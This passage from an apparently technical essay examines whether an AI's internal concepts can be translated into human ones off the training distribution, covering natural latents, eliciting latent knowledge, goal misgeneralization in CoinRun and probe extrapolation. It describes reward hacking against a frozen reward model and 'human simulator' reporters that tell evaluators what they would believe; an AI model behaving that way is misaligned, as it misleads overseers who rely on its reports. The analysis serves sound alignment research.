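In their own method, the agent predicts how learning from a new experience would change its behaviour, and rejects the experience if the new behaviour would be worse by its current estimate of value. The method doesn't penalise distance from a reference. It did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven of their tasks. However, its formal guarantee assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate for the predicted behaviour, and a change of distribution puts that accuracy in doubt.

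One of their comparisons tests what happens when an agent optimises against a fixed decoder. They fitted a reward model to data without any hacking, froze it and trained agents to maximise its predictions. In five of the seven tasks, these agents matched those trained on the true reward. In another task, where the supervisor was sometimes absent, the frozen model led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

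## What is proved about translating AI concepts into human ones, on and off the training distribution

The bounds for a shifted distribution all start from a decoder already fitted and tested under P. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions such a decoder exists, whatever features the AI uses. Finding it is a separate problem, and training the AI to answer questions about the concept may not solve it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that even correct feedback on every training question may not produce an AI that answers other questions honestly.

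### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a person and an AI each have a probabilistic model of two observations, A and B, such as the readings of two gauges on the same fuel tank. Each model explains the observations with *latent variables*, quantities that are inferred rather than observed. Let the concept Y be a latent variable in the person's model and the features X be one in the AI's model.

X *mediates* between A and B if A and B are independent given X. If the two gauges err for unrelated reasons, the tank's contents mediate between them, because someone who already knows the tank is full learns nothing about the second gauge by reading the first. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium mediates between the detailed states of well-separated regions.

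A variable Y is *redundant* over observations A and B if each alone determines Y almost surely, meaning that there are functions f and g with Y = f(A) = g(B) with probability one. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of a photograph, to the extent that each patch shows the colour. A redundant variable that also mediates is a *natural latent*.

The central theorem is that if X mediates between A and B, and Y is redundant over them, then X determines Y almost surely.

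To see why, we fix a value x of the features. Given X = x, the observations A and B are independent, so f(A) and g(B) are independent too. But both equal Y with probability one, so Y is independent of itself. If an event is independent of itself, its probability p satisfies p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1. Given X = x, Y therefore takes a single value with probability one, and the decoder outputs that value at x.

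The approximate version measures each failure in bits. Let m be the *mediation error* I(A;B|X), the average amount that A still reveals about B once one knows X. Let r₁ = H(Y|A) and r₂ = H(Y|B) be the *redundancy errors*. Then

H(Y|X) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂.

The proof uses the chain rule for entropy. The uncertainty H(Y|X) is the sum of I(Y;A|X), which learning A would remove, and H(Y|A,X), which would remain. The remaining part is at most r₁. The part that A removes is at most the information A gives about Y and B together, given X. That information equals I(A;B|X) + I(A;Y|B,X), which is at most m + r₂.

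Suppose the tank is full half the time and each gauge independently gives a wrong reading 1% of the time. The contents then have a redundancy error of about 0.081 bits for each gauge, so any features that mediate exactly between the gauges leave at most 0.162 bits of uncertainty about the contents, and the best decoder is wrong at most about 8% of the time. The AI might use the first gauge's reading as its latent variable. This mediates trivially, because once that reading is known, the second gauge adds no information about it. The decoder is then wrong 1% of the time, well within the bound.

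### The translation guarantee

To apply the theorem to a person and an AI, Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models assign the same joint distribution to A and B. In the person's model, f(A) = g(B) with probability one, so the same holds in the AI's model, where X mediates between A and B. In the exact case, the proof needs only that the AI's distribution of A and B is absolutely continuous with respect to the person's, because then the event f(A) ≠ g(B) also has probability zero in the AI's model.

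Under their assumption, if a person's concept is a natural latent and the AI's features mediate between the same observations, the person can be sure that the concept is a function of those features. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this as a way of connecting the person's model to the AI's, since simple conditions on the internals of one establish something about those of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the person's concept mediates between A and B, and the person wants it to be a function of *every* mediator that an AI with the same predictions could use. The AI could use either A or B as its mediator, so the concept must be a function of A alone and also of B alone, which is what redundancy means. No weaker condition gives the guarantee unless one knows more about the AI's features. For example, the exact position of the first gauge's needle is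 not redundant, and an AI could explain the relation between the gauges without representing it.

An AI that predicts well will have features that mediate. Suppose a network reads A and predicts B using only the features X that it computes from A. If its predictions match the true distribution of B given A, then A adds nothing about B once X is known, so X mediates exactly. If its average prediction loss is δ bits above the minimum possible, the mediation error is at most δ bits. Like the KL divergence, this excess adds up over tokens, so for a long text the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything about a yes-or-no concept.

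Redundancy is perhaps the harder condition to meet. Either half of a long document is usually enough to identify its language. But if a program has a security flaw in a single line, the half without that line may contain no sign of the flaw.

The theorem also doesn't specify the decoder or which of a network's internal numbers make up X. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

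### A coin's bias and two medians

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A is the first 1,000 flips and B is the next 1,000. X is the bias, which mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. Y is the median of A when heads count as 1 and tails as 0, so it is 1 if most of those flips are heads and 0 if most are tails. The calculation counts a tie as 1.

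The first batch determines Y exactly, so r₁ = 0. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always. Its number of heads is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and each count gives a distribution for the number of heads in the first batch. Averaging the remaining uncertainty about Y over these counts gives r₂ ≈ 0.058 bits. As a check, they note that 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

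The theorem as stated doubles the larger redundancy error, which bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. A decoder that outputs 1 whenever the bias is above one half is wrong about 1.3% of the time.

These figures are averages over all the coins, and nearly all the errors come from almost fair coins. If every coin in deployment has a bias between 0.49 and 0.51, the same decoder is wrong about 38% of the time, and the uncertainty is about 0.94 bits. The theorem still holds for these coins, but the redundancy error is much larger, because two batches from an almost fair coin often have different medians.

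### What happens outside the shared distribution

The mediation error, the redundancy errors and H(Y|X) are all averages under the distribution on which the person and the AI agree, so the guarantee doesn't cover states that have probability zero under that distribution.

Suppose both gauges are always right under P. The concepts "the tank is full" and "the gauges read full" are then equal almost surely, and both are natural latents over the two readings. The theorem therefore guarantees a decoder for each, and the same decoder works for both. If ice jams both gauges at "full" while the tank is empty, the two concepts have different values, so this decoder must be wrong about one of them.

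The theorem does not apply to the tank's contents under a distribution Q that includes the ice, because the contents are no longer a natural latent under Q. Even when the tank is empty, a "full" reading on the first gauge is evidence that the second also reads "full", so the contents do not mediate between the gauges. Neither reading determines the contents, either. If the ice always jams both gauges together, their common reading is still a natural latent. The theorem then guarantees a translation of that reading, but the person wanted to know about the fuel.

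### How little noise destroys exact sharing

The Gács–Körner common information K(A;B) is the largest entropy that a variable redundant over A and B can have.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give the example of two systems that label the same objects at a road junction. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". The finest labels that both can work out on their own are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". If the second system labels a person as a sedan once in a million times, neither system can be certain that the other agrees on whether an object is a person or a light vehicle. The only shared labels left are "heavy vehicle" and "anything else". If heavy vehicles and cars were also confused on rare occasions, no shared label would distinguish one object from another.

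*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains that the common information is zero unless the possible pairs of values fall into separate blocks. In Banerjee's example, A and B each take two values in each of two blocks. Every pair within a block has probability (1 − δ)/8, and every pair across blocks has probability δ/8. When δ = 0, A and B share one bit, which is the block they are both in. Any positive δ makes pairs across blocks possible and reduces the common information to zero. At δ = 10⁻⁶, however, the mutual information, which measures how much each reveals about the other on average, is still about 0.99998 bits.

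Collecting more data does not restore the shared information. Gács and Körner's original definition uses long sequences of independent pairs and allows the two sides to disagree, as long as the probability of disagreement shrinks to zero. Banerjee points out that this gives no more shared information per pair than requiring perfect agreement from the start.

Mediation has a measure of its own. Aaron Wyner's common information C(A;B) is the smallest amount of information about A and B that any mediator must carry. Karakasis and Saad show that

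K(A;B) ≤ I(A;B) ≤ C(A;B),

where I(A;B) is the mutual information. All three are equal exactly when some variable is both redundant and a mediator. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects these quantities to natural latents, with Gács and Körner's measure corresponding to redundancy and Wyner's to mediation.

For two fair bits that disagree 1% of the time, K is 0, I is about 0.919 bits and C is about 0.990 bits, so no exact natural latent exists even though the bits are nearly identical. Two variables with a joint normal distribution and a correlation of 0.999 have about 4.5 bits of mutual information, but K is again 0. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects".

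A language model with an untruncated softmax gives every finite string positive probability, so any 100 tokens can follow any other 100 tokens. All pairs of 100-token passages therefore form a single block. The two passages have no exact natural latent unless they are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent.

In practice, one therefore has to rely on the approximate theorem, whose errors change gradually. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Wyner's measure is continuous in the distribution, while Gács and Körner's isn't. In Banerjee's example with δ = 10⁻⁶, the block containing A has a redundancy error of only about 0.00002 bits with respect to B.

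### Nearly equal predictions

The guarantee is more fragile if the person and the AI make slightly different predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel receives a message A of one million random bits and outputs B. One observer is almost certain that B is a copy of A, while the other is almost certain that B is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

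The KL divergence between the two observers' predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a message of a million bits. The message is a natural latent for the observer who expects a copy. A constant is a natural latent for the observer who expects noise, because that observer treats the two strings as almost exactly independent. The relevant errors are below a billionth of a bit in both cases. But nobody could translate the message into the constant, because the constant contains none of the message's million bits.

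Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, even if it is small compared with the message. One commenter on the post compared the case to a short scientific paper that decides between two theories, after which people reasonably describe the whole system differently. Others questioned whether human experience and an AI's training data differ in this way. These are fair objections to the example as a model of real disagreement, but they don't restore the theorem, which would need a bound on the difference between the two latents in terms of the difference in predictions.

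The post proves one such bound for a latent variable built by resampling each observation given all the others. The bound gets weaker as the number of observations grows, so it works best for a few large observations.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a decoder exists, developers still have to find it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. They call the part that answers questions the *reporter*. It is a decoder that developers train on people's judgements.

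Suppose an AI observes both the gauge and the weight of a fuel tank, and the weight always shows the amount of fuel. The features then determine the contents in every state, so even strict refinement holds. A supervisor who can see only the gauge asks whether the tank is full and rewards answers that match the reading, which is always right during training.

One reporter answers from the weight and another from the gauge. Both receive full reward throughout training, but when the tank is empty and the gauge is stuck at "full", the first answers "empty" and the second answers "full". Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a reporter that translates the AI's own knowledge a *direct translator*, and one that predicts what a person would believe a *human simulator*. The decoder is again not unique, but here the wrong one follows a systematic rule, and its errors are exactly those the supervisor would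 miss.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to state the problem. These are graphs whose arrows show which variables influence which, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. A change of distribution is an *intervention*, which replaces the process that generates some of the variables. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and the intervention jams the wind gauge so that it always shows no wind. An *agent* is a rule that assigns a policy, or way of behaving, to every distribution. It is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy for each one earns the highest possible expected reward on that distribution.

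An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent in suitable environments if every observation that has positive probability leaves only one possible value for the concept. This condition is almost-sure refinement, with the agent's observations as the features. When it holds, developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones.

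The difficulty arises from *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let U be the reward the developers intend and V some other reward. The training environment is ambiguous between U and V if they have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. V *substantially diverges* from U if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for V performs very badly as measured by U.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the method may output an agent that pursues V under new distributions. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for V under every distribution. This agent is also optimal for U in training because the environment is ambiguous, so the method may output it. But since V diverges substantially from U, the agent does very badly by U under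 some other distribution.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to question answering. U rewards true answers, and V rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions but makes some under another distribution. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may then output an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. For example, engineers might correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty. An AI trained on these labels could learn to predict faults, or to predict which faults an engineer would notice. These predictions would differ on programs with subtler bugs that the engineers would miss.

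If the evaluator is right with probability one under every training distribution, it can be wrong under a new distribution only on a set of states that had probability zero under all of them. More training examples from the same distributions therefore cannot help correct these errors.

Errors in the feedback can make training favor the wrong reporter. Suppose the gauge sticks in 1% of training cases and the weight reveals when this happens. The reporter that uses the weight then earns 99% of the available reward, and the one that predicts the gauge earns all of it. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes such learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the mistakes are random and the AI can't predict them, an honest policy may still earn the most reward.

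This theorem is compatible with the one on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell show when the AI's features contain the concept, while Friedl and colleagues show that rewarding correct answers may not produce a reporter that uses it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so they don't deal with the difficulty that natural latents address.

### Is training indifferent?

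Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its premise that training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The "may" in the theorem's conclusion comes from this premise, and the proof adds that a dishonest agent with full reward exists. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that agent.

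The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This follows only if all such strategies are indifferent, which isn't obvious. Even when two agents earn the same reward, a learning algorithm can have an *inductive bias* towards one of them because of the network's architecture, its initial weights or a tendency towards simple functions.

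The earlier example of fitting ax + by to data on the line y = 0 shows this. Every value of b fit the data equally well, but gradient descent always kept the initial one.

Friedl and colleagues could reply that their definition concerns what developers know. If nobody understands a bias, developers cannot use it to rule out the evaluation simulator, even if training would never produce it. This seems right if the question is whether developers can be certain. But developers with good evidence that a bias favours honest reporters could reasonably expect to get one, and the theorem is not evidence against that. The theorem also does not settle whether feedback based on the AI's internals could distinguish the two reporters. Without such feedback, some further assumption is needed to choose between them.

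The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about human reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about every emerald examined later. Which word seems simpler depends on the words a person starts with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green". Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in successful predictions. What counts as simple for a trained model likewise depends on its architecture and the features it has already learned,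 which act as its vocabulary.

### Which goal agents learned in CoinRun

Experiments can show what a particular bias favours. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games in which two goals earned the same or similar reward, then changed the games to separate the goals. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" were equally good goals.

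| Game | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | Went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

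The agents stayed competent. In CoinRun they still dodged the obstacles but headed to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, to distinguish it from failures where an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

Reaching the coin is a noisy measure of the agent's goal, because the coin sometimes lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. Without the baseline, someone might have thought from the 59% that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

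Two parts of the same CoinRun agent learned different goals. The *actor* chooses the agent's moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The goals "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" had all been equivalent in training.

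The results are evidence that training is not indifferent. The agents behaved consistently across different random starting points. In the maze with coloured objects, the agent chose the object of the right colour over the object of the right shape in 89% of 102 trials. A preference that strong and consistent must come from the architecture, the training algorithm or the images. It did not help a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines, and the training reward would not have revealed it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier than the intended one, for example because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

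When the coin was placed at random in only 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the tests, and more randomisation helped further. If a policy that ignores the coin still reaches it in about 55% of the altered levels, as in the 2023 experiment, it misses the coin in only about 1% of all training levels. The randomisation made the states that separate the two goals rare instead of null, which was enough for the reward to favour the intended goal.

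The altered levels don't have to cover every position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. This agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Coins in the other 80% still had probability zero in training, so a goal such as "get the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise go to the end" fitted the training data just as well, but the inductive bias favoured the goal the designers wanted.

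The maze required much more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese.

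## Assumptions that extend agreement beyond the training data

One CoinRun agent learned to collect coins in new places, but its training data did not guarantee that it would. A guarantee about states that P never produces requires an assumption that rules out decoders that fit the data but are wrong on those states. Stronger assumptions rule out more decoders but are more likely to be false.

An assumption about the decoder can settle how to read a blank gauge when the data don't. It can't help when the gauge sticks, because then no decoder is right in every state. Assuming continuity, analyticity or linearity is therefore useful only if some decoder is right about the new states, in which case the assumption helps ensure that the fitted decoder is that one.

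### Continuity

If two continuous decoders agree with probability one, they agree everywhere on the support of the features' distribution. If they disagreed at some point of the support, then by continuity they would also disagree throughout a small ball around it. Every ball around a point of the support has positive probability, so they would disagree with positive probability.

Assuming that decoders are continuous removes some of the freedom that almost-sure agreement leaves. With data spread evenly over [0,1], two decoders can both be right almost surely and still disagree everywhere on the Cantor set, but if both are continuous, they must agree on all of [0,1]. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee agreement outside the support. For example, x and x + max(0, x − 1) are both continuous and are identical on [0,1], but at x = 3 they equal 3 and 5.

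If neither decoder's output changes by more than L per unit of distance, then the decoders' outputs differ by at most 2Ld at distance d from the support. This bound is useful only close to the data.

For yes-or-no concepts, the continuity assumption has to apply to the probe's numerical score instead of its final answer. A continuous function that takes only the values 0 and 1 can't change within a connected region, so any probe that gives both answers there must jump somewhere. Errors can therefore remain exactly on the boundary, like the ties at u = 1/2 in the square.

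### Analyticity

A function is *analytic* if, near every point, it equals a power series built from its derivatives at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that an analytic function on a connected open region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The difference between two analytic decoders is also analytic, so if they agree on any set of positive volume in such a region, they agree throughout it.

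In one dimension, this holds because zeros are isolated. Near a zero at a, an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere equals (x − a)ᵏ times a factor that isn't zero at a, so it has no other zeros close by. An appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) extends this to more dimensions by cutting a small region into parallel lines. The zeros on each line are isolated and have zero total length, so the zeros in the whole region have zero volume.

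Smoothness isn't enough to extend agreement beyond the training data. The function that equals exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 otherwise has derivatives of every order everywhere, but it is zero on half of the line and positive on the other half, so it isn't analytic at 0.

Many neural networks aren't analytic either, because they use the *ReLU* function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero and makes the whole network piecewise linear. A unit can output zero on all the training data and become positive beyond it. For example, max(0, x − 1) does this if x is never above 1 in the training data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) cites results that ReLU networks trained on squared error tend to extrapolate linearly, under specific assumptions. These results are evidence about which decoder training will produce, but other decoders of the same form still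 fit the data.

The theorem also doesn't apply when data lie on a thin surface, as in the data-manifold picture. For example, the functions 2x and 2x + 3y are analytic on the whole plane and agree on the line y = 0, which has no area. If two analytic functions agree on part of a connected analytic surface, they agree on the rest of that surface, but they can still differ off it.

Finally, the theorem requires numerical values, which yes-or-no labels don't provide. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 and the label records whether x is positive. The scores x and x(4 − x²) have the same sign at every data point, so both give the right label. At x = 3, outside that range, the scores are 3 and −15, so they give opposite labels.

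### How fast small errors grow

Exact agreement is rare in practice, and analyticity gives a much weaker guarantee when agreement is only approximate. Suppose the decoder and the concept are both polynomials of degree at most n in a single feature, and they differ by at most ε on [−1, 1]. Outside the interval, they can differ at x by up to ε × |Tₙ(x)|, where Tₙ is the nth *Chebyshev polynomial*. Tₙ stays between −1 and 1 on the interval, and no polynomial of degree n that does so grows faster outside it.

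The first two Chebyshev polynomials are T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x, and each later one follows from the rule Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2x Tₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x). Their values at x = 2 are 1, 2, 7, 26, 97 and so on, up to T₁₀(2) = 262,087. An error of 10⁻⁶ on the interval [−1, 1] can therefore grow to about 0.26 at x = 2.

| Largest possible error if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Degree 10 | Degree 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1.1 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
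| x = 1.5 | 0.008 | 114 |
| x = 2 | 0.26 | 137,000 |

In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) study how to extend an analytic function beyond [−1, 1] from slightly inaccurate values at evenly spaced points. Once there are enough points, adding more doesn't change the size of the extrapolation error. For a probe, exact agreement over a large region would determine the concept everywhere, but agreement to six decimal places may not determine it at twice the range of the data.

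### Linearity

Linear decoders extrapolate far better. For a straight line, the growth factor at x = 2 is only 2. The data also need only vary in enough directions, and don't have to fill any volume.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when a person's ratings of some cases of an AI's behaviour determine the ratings of all possible cases. The paper assumes that each case has a list of properties, such as how simple a piece of code is, and that its rating is a weighted sum of those properties with unknown weights. The known ratings are then enough if the rated cases *span* all cases, meaning that every case is a linear combination of rated ones. For instance, if a and b are rated cases and a new case equals 2a − b, its rating must be twice the rating of a minus the rating of b.

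Suppose there are two features and the concept is Y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A person gives the case (1, 1) the value 3 and the case (2, 2) the value 6. The second judgement adds no information, because each implies only that w₁ + w₂ = 3. The weights (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all fit. They all give (5, 5) the value 15, but they give (1, 0) the values 2, 3 and 0 respectively. Adding any number t to the first weight and subtracting it from the second still fits both judgements, and it changes the value of a case by t(x₁ − x₂). Lang and Forré call the set of changes that the judgements don't rule out the *ambiguity*.

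If the person also says that (1, 2) has the value 4, then w₂ must be 1 and w₁ must be 2, and these weights give the value of every case. Knowledge about the weights can replace this second judgement. For example, someone who already knew that w₁ is twice w₂ would need only the first.

The added case should point in a clearly different direction from the others. With weights (2, 1), the case (1, 1.01) has the value 3.01. If the person reports 3.02 instead, solving the equations gives weights of (1, 2), so an error of 0.01 in one judgement changes the value of (1, 0) from 2 to 1.

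The span condition applies to the properties that the person *believes* a case to have, since the rating depends on those. In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and believes that none of the four has one. The ratings are therefore compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one that rewards them. Adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

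This works only if the developers know what the evaluator believed. If they assumed the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability in the original four blocks, they would get a definite but wrong answer. The other ratings fix the weight on validity, and the vulnerable block gets exactly the rating its validity alone would earn, so they would conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter.

Lang and Forré also show that an AI's features can replace the human's properties if a single linear map turns those features into the human properties, both as they really are and as the person believes them to be. The span condition then has to hold for the AI's features. If these features vary in 4,096 independent directions, meeting the condition takes at least 4,096 rated cases, and people must be able to judge every direction.

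### Linearly encoded concepts without a linear decoder

Many researchers expect linear probes to work because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network's activations are weighted sums of directions, one for each concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations having this form doesn't make the concepts linearly decodable. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions (*superposition*), so long as only a few are active at once.

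For example, let concepts A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in a two-dimensional space. An activation is the sum of the directions of the active concepts. Suppose the training data contain every combination of at most two active concepts except A with C.

| Active concepts | Activation | Does the first number exceed 1/2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| A | (1, 0) | Yes |
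| B | (0, 1) | No |
| C | (−2, −1) | No |
| A and B | (1, 1) | Yes |
| B and C | (−2, 0) | No |
| A and C (not in training) | (−1, −1) | No |

A linear probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 1/2 detects A perfectly in training but misses it in the new combination. No other linear probe is correct in all seven cases either, because the activation for "none" lies halfway between those for "A and B" and "A and C". Any linear probe that detects A in both of these must also detect it in "none". But all seven activations are different, so the features still determine A, through a nonlinear decoder.

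For a realistic case of a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions.

Nonlinear methods need the concepts' directions, which are hard to find. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions in simulations, an algorithm that searched for the few active concepts behind each activation recovered those concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to find such directions, failed on new combinations, mainly because many of the directions they learned were substantially wrong.

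### Compositional structure

Even if every circumstance appears in the data, some combinations may not, and predicting those requires assuming something about how the circumstances combine.

Suppose a quantity depends on two factors, each of which can be low or high. It is 5 when both are low, 7 when only the first is high and 8 when only the second is high. These three observations don't determine its value when both are high. If the effects add, the value is 7 + 8 − 5 = 10. If they multiply, it is 7 × 8 / 5 = 11.2. If the factors are two chemicals that are harmless separately and toxic together, neither rule works.

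*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger result for the additive case, without labels for the factors. The paper's "decoder" generates an image from hidden factors, which is the opposite direction from a probe, so "generator" is a clearer word here. An *additive* generator makes one image from each group of factors and adds the images together. If each group describes one object, the result is a scene with several objects.

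Suppose a network learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them with an additive generator, which produces one part of the image from each group of numbers and sums the parts. If the true process is also additive and the rebuilt images are perfect, then under further conditions each group of learned numbers corresponds to one true group, although the order of the groups and the scale within each may differ. The learned generator also matches the true one on every combination of group values seen in training, even if those values never appeared together. This follows from the first result, because if each part is right for all the values seen, the sum is right for any combination of them.

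In one experiment, the images showed two balls at different heights, and the training set contained no image with both balls in the upper half. The additive generator could produce such images, but a non-additive one couldn't. On these images, the additive model's learned factors matched the true heights with an average score of 89.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the non-additive model, though both models reconstructed the training images accurately.

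The theorem's conditions show how the result can fail:

- If one ball can hide another, the image is no longer the sum of two separate images.
- If the training data fall into disconnected regions, a learned factor can follow the first ball in one region and the second ball in another.
- If the true generator is linear, any invertible linear mixture of the factors fits equally well, so the learned factors may not match the true ones.
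- If the factors take only separate values instead of varying continuously, the theorem doesn't apply, which excludes many properties of text.

Later work replaces strict additivity with weaker or different conditions. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* describes a theorem by Brady and colleagues that allows factors to interact, as long as the effect of changing one factor is a polynomial of limited degree in the others. The polynomial's values in a small region then determine it everywhere, but the earlier warning about small errors in polynomial extrapolation applies here too.

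*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) assumes that the features of each combination are the sum of one vector for each concept value. Under that assumption, seeing every value in two combinations is enough to train a linear classifier that is right about all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. But the assumption must also hold for the 80 unseen combinations, and a test on the 20 seen ones can't confirm that. In a more general setting, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves that agreement extends to an unseen condition exactly when certain equations that link the two models on the observed conditions also hold for the unseen one.

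A probe that reads a concept from an image has to run the image-generating process backwards, so a correct generator alone is not enough. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) compares models that learn to generate images with models that only map images to answers, testing both on objects in unseen combinations. All the models scored above 99% on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, two generative models scored 83% and 79% after an additional step called replay, while two non-generative models scored almost zero. Additive structure is perhaps easier to build into a model of how scenes produce images than into one that maps images directly to concepts.

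### Tests by intervention

Under P, the fuel gauge and the tank always match, so observing them can't show which one affects the other. Pushing the needle to "full" while the tank is empty shows which one does, because the tank stays empty. This intervention creates a state that has probability zero under P.

Researchers can do something similar inside a network. They couldn't tell from the training rewards whether the answers of the AI that observes both the gauge and the tank's weight depended on the gauge or the weight. This ambiguity is behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. But if the gauge and the weight each have their own internal feature, a researcher can run the AI on a full tank and replace the weight feature with its value from a run on an empty tank. The answer depends on the weight if it changes to "empty" and on the gauge if it stays "full".

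*Causal abstraction* turns this into a general test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of the coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. Copying a variable's coordinates from one run to another should change the network's output exactly as copying the variable changes the algorithm's output. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which it does.

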